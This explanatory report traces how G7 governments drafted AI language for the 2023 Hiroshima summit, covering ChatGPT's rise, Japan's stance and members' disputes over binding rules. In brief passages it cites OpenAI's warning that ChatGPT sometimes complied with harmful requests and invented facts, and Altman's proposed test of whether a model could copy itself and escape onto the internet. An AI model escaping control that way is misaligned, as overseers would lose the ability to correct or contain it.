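# How the G7's AI Language Was Drafted for the 2023 Hiroshima Summit

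## What did the G7 agree on AI in Hiroshima, and why was it on the agenda?

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum where the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States meet once a year, joined by the European Union. Japan held the chair in 2023 and hosted the summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. The leaders issued a joint communiqué on 20 May, in which they told "relevant ministers" to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, where a working group would discuss generative AI by the end of the year (G7, 2023, para. 38). Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content on request. The best known was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released six months earlier.

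The leaders ordered only talks, and paragraph 38 puts no duty on any company. They suggested that the ministers discuss governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation, and responsible use. They wanted help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that does research and sets policy standards, and from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which runs practical projects. The leaders also accepted that members might pursue "trustworthy AI" by different means, which left room for both the EU's AI Act, a binding law then under negotiation, and the voluntary measures that Japan and the United States preferred.

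The G7's texts on AI repeatedly use the word "interoperability", which ordinarily means that separate systems can work together, as when a phone on one network calls a phone on another. The G7 applied the idea to rules. Suppose a Japanese firm tests its hiring software against a voluntary Japanese guideline, and a European regulator accepts the results as evidence under binding European law. The two sets of rules are interoperable to that extent, even though neither government has changed its rules.

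Technical standards are one way to do this. They are agreed specifications for building or testing a product, such as how to measure a system's error rate or what its documentation must contain. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, write them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. If two countries with different laws rely on the same test, a company can run it once for both.

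AI was a small item at Hiroshima. The communiqué opens with two lists of aims, and AI comes last of the ten in the second, after migration and people smuggling. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 653 commitments from the summit as a whole, of which six concerned AI. (He works with the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which tallies what the leaders promise and then checks whether they did it.)

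### How a G7 text is made

*The value of the G7* (Boehm, 2019) describes a group with no charter, no common secretariat and no voting. Boehm had prepared summits for several Canadian prime ministers and writes about the work with some affection. The chair passes to a different country each January, and the host leader picks the themes and decides how many meetings of ministers will feed into the summit. The EU takes part in everything but never chairs the group. The short guide *About G7* calls it an observer, while IEU Monitoring, a site on EU affairs, says it has all the responsibilities of membership.

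The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023, with three Japanese ministers sharing the chair. They adopted the *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) and an annexed action plan on interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI. In the declaration, they proposed future G7 discussions on generative AI and encouraged the leaders to take note of their work. Three weeks later, the leaders ordered those discussions and set a deadline.

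The leaders' text goes through a different process. Each leader has a personal representative, called a "sherpa" after the guides who help climbers reach a summit (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *The G7*). Japan's sherpa in 2023 was the diplomat Keiichi Ono. Two weeks before the Hiroshima summit, The Japan Times (2023) reported that sherpas hold a series of meetings from the start of the year so that the leaders have time to reach agreement. Specialist groups work below the sherpas; Boehm counted some 34 negotiating groups under the French chair in 2019. By custom, the sherpas send any wording they cannot settle to the leaders in square brackets, which show that it is still in dispute.

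Leaders usually work from a text that the sherpas have prepared, according to Agence Europe's *A final declaration developed in an innovative way*, a report on the 2019 Biarritz summit, where Emmanuel Macron started without one. The host's team normally writes the first draft. There is little first-hand evidence of this, but in an interview with Van Dusen (2019), in *Policy Q&A*, Boehm recalled that a Canadian colleague drafted much of the communiqué for the 1995 Halifax summit, which Canada hosted. The host can also choose the form of the outcome. Before the 2018 Charlevoix summit, Canada feared that the communiqué might fail, so it negotiated seven separate agreements in advance, one of them on AI.

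It had reason to worry, because everything needs consensus, and one unwilling member can block what the other six and the EU want. According to Boehm, the United States did this on climate at both the 2017 and 2018 summits. The usual remedy is to soften a phrase until nobody objects, and before Charlevoix he feared a "lowest common denominator" text that would mean little. Sometimes the members no longer try to agree on a joint text. In May 2026, Adnkronos' *G7 Seen Skipping Joint Communique at June Summit* (2026) reported that negotiators were planning a second summit in a row without a joint communiqué. In 2023, however, it was still ordinary for the seven to agree on a long document covering nearly everything.

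None of what the leaders agreed in Hiroshima is law. IEU Monitoring calls a summit communiqué "politically binding", which means a government that ignores it may be embarrassed in front of its partners but cannot be taken to court. The risk of embarrassment seems to have some effect. Kirton puts average compliance with the leaders' AI commitments at 92%, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. But the AI average rests on only four assessed commitments, and many G7 promises on AI are easy to keep. At Hiroshima, for example, the leaders undertook to advance discussions, take stock and support the work of others.

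More than one version of the communiqué is in circulation. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Documents and Materials* carries a notice that the ministry made editorial changes to the summit texts as of 6 October. The US government's copy, the G7's *Joint Statement* (2023), has a goal of mobilising "$600 billion" for infrastructure, where a Japanese university's copy has "up to $600 billion". The sentence on AI in the opening list is the same in both.

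### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and would sometimes comply with harmful requests. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. revolution is here* that ChatGPT had a million users within about five days and more than 100 million monthly users by January. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram took about two and a half years.

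The 100 million figure, widely repeated and usually without its source, is an estimate that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published on 1 February 2023. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports that the analysts cited data from the web-analytics firm Similarweb, which showed an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. The Ukrainian site Mezha, citing the same research, gives 57 million monthly users in the first month. The exact total is uncertain because OpenAI did not supply the count and visitors to a website are not quite the same as users of a product. The speed of growth is much harder to doubt, since even with an error of a third either way, ChatGPT would have grown far faster than TikTok.

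Companies reacted within weeks. According to Bove, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, Google reportedly declared a "code red", and Baidu, China's leading search engine, planned to release its own chatbot as early as March. Governments then faced a race between some of the world's largest firms, in more than one country, over a product the public was already using.

On 14 March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that the company advised taking "great care" with it because it could still present invented facts as true. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "still flawed, still limited".

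The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also called for new AI regulatory authorities, outside audits, oversight of large computing resources, and liability for harm. Kahn (2023) reported the first wave of names on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

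Paragraph 38 calls for neither a pause nor a new authority. The reason the ministers and leaders gave for the Hiroshima AI Process was that generative AI was "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors", and it would be a stretch to credit the letter. But the letter probably made it awkward for the leaders to say nothing about AI, because it put a demand for government action on front pages less than two months before they were due to meet.

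AI governance would likely have been on the agenda at Takasaki even without ChatGPT. The ministers discussed it alongside data flows, undersea cables and competition, which the G7 had been working on for years. But it is hard to imagine the leaders ordering a separate process on generative AI, with a deadline that same year, if ChatGPT had not been released.

### What the G7 had already agreed

The G7's work on AI began in 2016, when Japan last held the presidency before Hiroshima. At a ministerial meeting in Takamatsu that April, the Japanese communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed eight principles for AI development, including human control over AI networks and respect for dignity and privacy (The Japan Times, 2016). Tsuchiya (2018), in a presentation to a United Nations forum, called the proposal a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", and the other countries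 agreed to discuss it. The leaders themselves took up AI at Charlevoix in 2018, in a "common vision" that endorsed "human-centric AI" and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. The OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted on 22 May 2019, was the first AI standard agreed between governments. It contains the OECD AI Principles, and a month later the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, drew on them for its own principles. Forty-two countries signed up to the OECD principles at the start. The OECD acknowledged that they had no legal force but said its earlier non-binding principles had still proved influential. In 2020 the G7 supported the launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI).

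Accounts differ on when the G7 began working on AI. Kirton, writing from Toronto, holds that Canada "invented" the G7's governance of AI in 2018, while the Takasaki ministers, meeting under Japanese chairs, dated the discussion to 2016. Both can be right, because Kirton counts only leaders' commitments, and the leaders made none on AI at their 2016 summit in Japan. They made 24 at Charlevoix in 2018, two in total over the next four years, and six at Hiroshima.

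Much of the G7's AI vocabulary predated ChatGPT. By 2019, "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI were stock phrases, and the preference for principles and voluntary codes over law was already established. At Takasaki, the ministers reaffirmed the OECD principles before turning to anything new. None of the leaders' earlier commitments in Kirton's list mentions generative AI, so the drafters in 2023 had to write new language on that subject.

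### Timeline, November 2022 to May 2023

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **1 January 2023:** Japan takes over the G7 chair.
- **1 February:** UBS publishes its estimate of 100 million monthly ChatGPT users.
- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **31 March:** Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary ban on ChatGPT.
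- **10 April:** Sam Altman meets Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in Tokyo.
- **30 April:** The G7 digital and technology ministers adopt the Takasaki declaration.
- **11 May:** Two committees of the European Parliament approve their version of the AI Act.
- **19 May:** The Hiroshima summit opens.
- **20 May:** The leaders issue the communiqué and order the Hiroshima AI Process.

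## Why was Japan, in the chair, so open to ChatGPT?

Sam Altman's first trip abroad after the release of ChatGPT was to Tokyo, where he met Kishida on 10 April 2023. Kishida was the first world leader Altman met as OpenAI's chief executive, according to Sim (2023) in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, a report for Singapore's Straits Times. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT ten days earlier, and other European countries were studying similar measures.

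Both sides told reporters what they had discussed, with different emphases. Hirokazu Matsuno, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, said the two men had exchanged views on the progress and merits of AI and on its risks, including privacy and copyright infringement. That comes from a Reuters story in Arab News' *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023). Altman summed up the talk as "the upsides of this technology and how to mitigate the downsides", and had more to tell about his plans. OpenAI was "looking at opening an office" in Japan and wanted its models to work better in Japanese. (It opened the Tokyo office a year later.)

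Matsuno said the government would consider using ChatGPT to lighten civil servants' workload, but only if concerns about privacy and cybersecurity were resolved. Aaj English TV's *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, places these remarks shortly before the meeting, so the government already held this position when Altman arrived. Asked about the Italian ban, Matsuno said only that Japan was aware of what other countries were doing.

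Altman also visited the headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), where he said he hoped Japan would play a part in adopting AI and making rules for it.

### What Japan hoped to gain

Japan is short of workers, and its ministers talked about ChatGPT mainly as a way to raise productivity. Sim counted at least six ministers who had publicly promoted ChatGPT by mid-May, including the farm and health ministers. The cities of Yokosuka and Kobe had approved it for tasks such as drafting press releases, and Japan's three largest banks had begun trials or were about to. Much of this adoption was cautious. Yokosuka and Kobe barred the use of personal information, and a government trial on website updates gave the chatbot only public material, according to The Decoder's *Japanese government tests ChatGPT for website updates* (2023).

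The government also thought that Japan had fallen behind in AI and could now catch up. A government source told the Asahi Shimbun, in a remark Sim quotes, that Japan was the tortoise "overtaking the hares as they are resting, due to regulations". This was optimistic, because the leading companies were American and the United States had no AI law like the one the EU was writing.

The LDP had been arguing since before Altman's visit that Japan needed to catch up. In a confidential draft of its *AI White Paper* (2023), dated 30 March, a party project team called for a new national AI strategy and said models like ChatGPT could spur economic growth. The team quoted one expert who expected the technology to affect nearly all white-collar work. The party published the paper in April. A year later, in the *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), it called the first paper the "big bang" of Japanese AI and set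 a goal of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country.

On 11 May, eight days before the summit, a new advisory body called the AI Strategy Council met for the first time, spending forty minutes with Kishida and several ministers. Its eight outside members came from universities, business and the law, and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired it. The AI Strategy Council's minutes (2023) record the members' remarks without naming the speakers.

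One member told Kishida that Japanese research and development was lagging. This member argued that Japan could build services on foreign models for the time being, but needed its own model at least as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Otherwise officials would be writing safety rules for a black box, and might hold back the technology by mistake. Another member worried about the trade deficit, which was already 4.7 trillion yen in information services and was forecast to reach nearly 10 trillion by 2030 in cloud services alone. On those figures, further digitisation by Japanese companies would make the country poorer unless it built its own industry.

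The members disagreed about regulation more than Japan's reputation might suggest. One wanted to use "soft law" (guidelines and standards without legal penalties) wherever possible, and suggested starting from existing statutes and the work of ISO's committees. Another thought the debate over hard law versus no law was becoming unproductive, and that a sensible statute against serious risks to human rights, security or democracy could help business because companies would know what the law required. A third speaker reported that some people at a recent World Economic Forum meeting wanted developers to go through something like drug approval before releasing a model.

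In his written statement, Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister, promised more computing power for Japanese developers, paid for at first from the previous year's supplementary budget. Sanae Takaichi, by then the science minister, wrote in hers that Japanese AI research was by no means poor, and that foreign companies had pulled ahead because they decided faster to invest heavily in an unproven technology.

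### The copyright exception

Part of Japan's openness was already in its copyright law. Parliament amended the Copyright Act in 2018, and since January 2019 Article 30-4 has let anyone use a copyrighted work without permission if the purpose is not to "enjoy" what the work expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. A company can generally copy a million novels to train a model, even for profit, because it is extracting statistical patterns from them rather than reading them for pleasure.

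The exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Nor does it cover a model's output, so the ordinary rules on infringement apply if a chatbot reproduces a protected story. EU law also allows commercial data mining, but it lets copyright owners opt out by reserving the right. Article 30-4 has no such opt-out, which made Japan unusually attractive to AI developers several years before ChatGPT was released.

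### Doubts at home

Japan's national association of newspaper publishers issued a statement on 17 May, two days before the summit opened, objecting to the way generative AI used news articles. Two governors had already refused to use ChatGPT in their offices. Naomichi Suzuki of Hokkaido urged caution, and Shinji Hirai of Tottori called handing matters to a machine "an affront to democracy", as Sim reported. The technology companies NEC and Hitachi were wary too.

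Even Taro Kono, the digital minister and one of Sim's six enthusiasts, had doubts. Three days before Altman's visit, he said that public offices could not adopt ChatGPT soon because it produced made-up information. In his *April 30th Press Conference*, he warned that careless handling of data could lead AI to violate human rights. The education ministry was working on guidelines for schools, amid fears about pupils' writing and thinking.

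On 2 June, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published a warning to OpenAI. It told the company not to collect sensitive personal data, such as medical histories, for training without people's consent, and to tell users in Japanese how it would use their data. It did not rule out further action.

Japan was permissive only by comparison. The Japanese and Italian regulators were both worried about personal data in ChatGPT, but Italy's ordered a halt while it waited for answers, and Japan's let the service run. The Japanese government also held back its own use of ChatGPT without restricting the public's.

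### Kishida's statements before the summit

By 20 April, Kishida had already confirmed that the summit would discuss ChatGPT and had told the Kyodo news agency that "International rules need to be created", according to Inquirer Technology's *Japan PM Kishida Says G7 Summit Will Discuss ChatGPT* (2023).

On 9 May Kishida invited six people in their thirties and forties who worked in and around AI to his office. One of them, Takahiro Anno, surprised him by speaking in a copy of the prime minister's voice. Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council at the meeting and promised to tackle the problems while weighing the technology's "potential and risks", as Jiji Press (2023) reported in *Japan Govt to Set Up Strategic Conference on AI*. Another guest, Fumiko Kudo, who worked for a body linked to the World Economic Forum, asked for international rules.

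Two days later Kishida told the new council that no country was committed entirely to promoting AI or entirely to regulating it, and that each was looking for a balance that suited its circumstances. He added that Japan should use the G7 chair to lead efforts to build a common understanding and make rules, because AI crosses borders. On 15 May he said he wanted to advance a "Hiroshima AI Process".

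Japan could consistently welcome ChatGPT and call for rules, so long as the rules were not a binding law like the EU's. Kishida did not specify in these statements what kind of rules he had in mind. By October, he was describing the goal as "guiding principles" and a "code of conduct" in a speech published in *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023). These voluntary measures suited a country that wanted to use foreign models now and build its own later.

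### Did Altman's visit put AI on the agenda?

AI was on Japan's draft agenda for the G7 ministers' meeting at Takasaki before Altman came to Tokyo on 10 April, so his influence on Kishida does not fully explain how AI reached the summit. *Recent Discussions of AI Governance in International Forums* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), dated 5 April, lists "Responsible AI and AI governance" as the third of seven items on that agenda. On 7 April, Kono said he wanted the ministers to discuss ChatGPT and issue a "united message of G7".

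Academics were also pressing the point. In March the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives (2023) published *A Path to AI Governance Cooperation*, a set of proposals for the summit, which expressed the hope that Japan could repeat its 2016 success at Takamatsu. Arisa Ema, a researcher at the institute, joined the AI Strategy Council in May.

Still, an agenda item on AI governance did not have to lead to a debate about ChatGPT. Nishigata, a communications ministry official, recalls in the slides *Greetings from Hosting Government* that the G7 working group had concentrated on interoperability and that the ministers "also discussed" generative AI. Kono told reporters at Takasaki that the Kishida government's key policy was the free flow of data between countries, and he came to generative AI late in his remarks. The other delegations seem to have wanted to talk mostly about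 generative AI. A participant quoted by the Yomiuri newspaper, in a report carried by Asia News Network (2023), said that every minister at the meeting brought up AI.

It is harder to explain how generative AI got from the ministers' agenda to the leaders'. Within ten days of meeting Altman, and before the ministers had gathered, Kishida confirmed that the summit would discuss it, so the meeting could have had some influence. But Italy's ban and the pause letter were also recent, and any of the three could have prompted him.

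Officials' later accounts do not mention Altman as a cause. Nishigata writes that the ministers' discussion "was escalated to the leaders". Yoichi Iida chaired the G7 working group on the Hiroshima AI Process. Under the heading "How it started", his slides with a colleague (Teramura and Iida, 2025, *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*) list the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the Takasaki and Hiroshima meetings. Iida's own slides, *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024), begin the history in 2016 and include Altman as an online guest at an event in 2024.

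Kishida said in October 2023 that he had proposed the Hiroshima AI Process at the summit, and that talks with "young researchers and AI developers" that year had shown him the possibilities of generative AI. Altman would count as one of those developers, but Kishida did not name him. In opening remarks at an OECD event, *Towards Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kishida said he had launched the process because international governance was needed.

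The closest account of Kishida's meeting with Altman comes from Seiji Kihara, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, who sat in on it. In his supporters' newsletter, *After the G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023), he describes the meeting and the Hiroshima AI Process one after the other but gives a separate reason for each. He writes that Kishida met Altman to hear directly from a developer, and that Japan created the process because AI crosses borders. Kihara doesn't say the meeting led to the process, though he was writing for voters and the claim would have flattered his prime minister.

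Governments are reluctant to credit an American company with their diplomacy, however, so Altman's absence from the official histories is weak evidence that he had no influence. The visit may well have increased Kishida's interest, and Altman told reporters that the prime minister was curious about the technology. The meeting came before the summit discussion, but the record does not establish that one caused the other.

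By 11 May, in any case, the ministers had already promised at Takasaki to hold further talks. Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, told the council that day that Japan would start the talks quickly and lead them. Kishida named the project four days later.

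## How far apart were the other members on binding rules?

When the ministers met at Takasaki, no G7 member had a general AI law in force. The EU was writing one and Canada had a bill before its parliament. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan relied on guidance and on laws written for other purposes. Hiroki Habuka grouped the countries similarly in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on the summit for the Washington think tank CSIS, with France, Germany, Italy and Canada favoring comprehensive binding rules and Japan, the UK and the US favoring guidance for particular sectors.

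### The EU's unfinished law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mostly by their use. It would ban a few uses as an "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring by governments (rating citizens by their behaviour). High-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure or screening job applicants, would stay legal but face strict requirements. Users of chatbots and other limited-risk systems would have to be told they were dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, would face no new requirements.

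ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because it has no single purpose. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Members of the European Parliament therefore added rules for the models themselves. They reached a preliminary deal on 27 April, two days before the Takasaki meeting opened, and two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* lists the additions. Companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT) would have to assess and reduce risks and register in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the models not to produce illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. Japan's copyright exception did not require such summaries. The committees also added bans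 on predictive policing based on profiling and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

On the day of the committee vote, DW's *EU lawmakers take first steps toward tougher AI rules* (2023) warned of "a long road ahead" before the text became law. The full Parliament backed its version only in June, by 499 votes to 28, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). It then had to negotiate with the Council, which represents the national governments.

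The timetable probably made the EU wary of commitments abroad. The Commission helped represent the EU at the G7, but it could not promise what Parliament and the Council would agree. If it signed a text praising voluntary codes for generative AI, opponents of the new duties could quote that text in Brussels. This is an inference from the calendar, and the Commission sounded cheerful in public. In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president in charge of technology policy, said at Takasaki that the meeting's conclusions showed the EU was "definitely not alone in this". She also predicted a political agreement on the AI Act within the year, and it came about three weeks before the year ended.

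Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, told Reuters that he opposed a pause in AI development and wanted innovation to continue within "certain guardrails that democracies have to set". He also said France would provide some exceptions for small AI developers under the EU law. Nishimura, the Japanese economy minister, had said before the talks that Japan wanted the G7 to agree on "agile or flexible governance" instead of "preemptive, catch-all regulation". Barrot's position was arguably closer to Nishimura's than the official labels suggest, though France still accepted that there should be a law.

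At the summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that AI systems should be accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory "regardless of their origin", Dawn reported. The last phrase mattered to the US government because the best-known systems were American.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was able to stop ChatGPT without an AI law by using EU privacy rules that had applied since 2018. It acted after a data breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment details was reported on 20 March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On 31 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company had not told people enough about how it used their data. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy. Altman wrote that the company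 would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder reported.

The order did not come from the government, however. The Garante is independent, and Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the ban disproportionate.

On 12 April the regulator published its conditions for lifting the ban and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) also required OpenAI to filter out children under 13 and older minors who lacked parental consent, and to run a publicity campaign by 15 May explaining how it used personal data for training. Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after meeting the regulator's demands. The investigation continued, and European privacy regulators set up a joint task force.

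ChatGPT was available again in every G7 country by the time the ministers met in Takasaki on 29 April. Italy's ban had lasted four weeks, but it showed that a European regulator could take the world's best-known AI product off the market using a law with no provisions specific to chatbots.

### The United States before the summit

The main American guide to managing the risks of AI was the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. NIST wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and intended it for voluntary use.

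President Joe Biden sounded undecided about how much more was needed. On 4 April a reporter asked him whether AI was dangerous, and he replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." Dawn and others reported only the first half of the answer, which makes him seem more relaxed than he was. Moments earlier, he had said that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, according to the transcript of his *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023). He also asked Congress for a privacy law.

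On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden attended briefly. Officials discussed the need for more openness about the companies' AI systems, ways to test those systems, and protection against attacks. They also asked the companies to follow NIST's framework and the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both non-binding. The companies made only a weak commitment, to "continue engaging with the Administration" (White House, 2023).

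During a session on the world economy in Hiroshima on 19 May, Biden told the other leaders about this meeting. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the leaders' discussion "a good start" and distinguished between what each country would legislate at home and how the group might align its approaches.

Only Congress could pass an American AI Act, so the administration could not have promised one. The Associated Press reported in Fortune on 16 May that there was "no immediate sign" of sweeping new rules from Congress like those under discussion in Europe. But federal agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

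### Altman asks for a licence

That same day, three days before the summit opened, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed three, as Hendrix recorded in *Transcript* (2023). A new agency would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Outside experts would audit the results.

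Altman wanted licensing for more powerful future systems, and conceded that the models available then did not need it. He suggested setting the threshold by computing power, which is easy to measure, or by what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

On paper this was stricter than the AI Act, since the European draft did not require a licence for a general-purpose model like GPT-4. Critics could reply that licences tend to protect the companies that already have them. Altman's enthusiasm for regulation also had limits. Eight days after the hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

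Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, agreed with Altman that a new agency was needed, and wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before any widespread release. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and said the EU's approach "makes a ton of sense". Several senators, among them the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Durbin also said the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down". The support voiced at the hearing was still far from producing a bill, and it came too late to change what American negotiators could offer in Hiroshima.

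### Britain and Canada

The British government's white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed no new AI law and no AI regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, would apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. Ministers expected to later give these regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles.

Whittaker pointed out in *Responsible AI and Global AI Governance* that Britain was taking a different path from the EU while also saying it wanted interoperability. Interoperability mattered even with separate rules, because British companies that sold AI in Europe would have to obey the AI Act whatever the British government decided.

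Canada's government had introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, which the House of Commons sent to committee in April 2023. The Act would have put legal duties on "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition to later regulations, so companies that spring could not be sure whether it covered them. Canada belongs with the EU in Habuka's grouping because it wanted a binding law, though it had decided much less about what the law would require. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

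### Where the grouping is too neat

Habuka sorted governments by the kind of law they were planning. That was reasonable in a short commentary, but it makes the European members look more united than they were. France, Germany and Italy all fall on the "binding" side of his division, yet in November 2023 they jointly proposed that makers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of the stricter rules the European Parliament wanted.

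It also makes the American side look less regulated than it was. American employers and lenders already had to obey anti-discrimination law, whether a person or a program made the decision. In the spring of 2023, an American company could face more legal risk from its AI under these laws than a European company faced under the AI Act, which was not yet in force.

### One hiring tool, two meanings of "risk-based"

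The Takasaki ministers agreed that AI rules should be "risk-based", but Habuka warned that the term's meaning varied from country to country.

Under the AI Act, the first step is to check whether the program's use is on a list. The Commission's high-risk list included recruitment, so the maker would have to document how the program works, check the quality of its training data and make human oversight possible before selling it. The Commission's draft would impose these duties however accurate the program was. Parliament's version was a little more flexible because it let a maker argue that a listed system posed no significant risk. If the program also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, Parliament's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace might rule it out.

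NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) instead defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, so the retailer has to estimate both. Suppose it receives applications from 2,000 qualified women and 2,000 qualified men a year, and tests show that the program wrongly rejects 5% of the women and 2% of the men. Each year, 100 women and 40 men would lose a fair chance at a job. The retailer must then decide how serious this is and whether it can reduce the number, for example by having a manager reread the rejected applications.

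NIST does not prescribe how much risk is too much. One retailer might drop the program while another kept it with extra checks, and both could say they had followed the framework. A village shop with ten applicants, whose owner reads every application, might reasonably rate the same program as low-risk. Either retailer would still have to obey American anti-discrimination law, and New York City law also required a yearly bias audit of such tools.

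The EU's method and NIST's are both "risk-based", but EU lawmakers sort most of the risks in advance, while companies using NIST's framework sort them case by case. Habuka thought the members' shared meaning of "risk-based" might be little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. Few governments would object to that principle, whatever they planned to do about AI.

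### The position in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, including employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use and contains no fines. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In September, McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw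 no quick route to a law (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

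## How did the disagreement shape the words?

In mid-April 2023, about two weeks before the ministers met in Takasaki, the Yomiuri Shimbun, a large Japanese daily, obtained drafts of their declaration and action plan. Asia News Network published the newspaper's first report in English as *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023). Each G7 country was applying its own AI rules under its own legal system. In the newspaper's paraphrase of the draft, the members would aim for "coherent governance" and share technology and evaluation criteria.

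The Yomiuri published a fuller account on 2 May, two days after the meeting, and Asia News Network (2023) also carried it. The drafts had included a policy of aiming for consistent AI rules, and the paper's sources said Europe "strongly resisted" it. Negotiators had also considered a phrase on assessing AI models under common standards, but left it out of the final declaration. The EU wanted to describe talks between governments on AI rules as a "long-term goal". Japan took the initiative and settled the disagreement with the word "interoperability".

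The EU, the G7's keenest regulator, opposed common rules, possibly because a common standard can make stricter rules harder to impose. Suppose the members had agreed on one test for hiring software, with one pass mark, and the European Parliament later wanted a stricter one. A company that had passed the G7 test would have grounds to object, and so would its government. The Yomiuri gave roughly this explanation, writing that Europe "is believed" to have worried that Japan and the United States might pull the discussion towards lighter rules and leave the EU unable to impose its own. It quoted no European official on the point.

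The account of the resistance comes from one newspaper, the Yomiuri, and its unnamed sources. The Yomiuri had documents for the drafts but only its sources' word for who had objected to them. Those sources may well have been Japanese officials, who had a reason to present the outcome as Japan's achievement.

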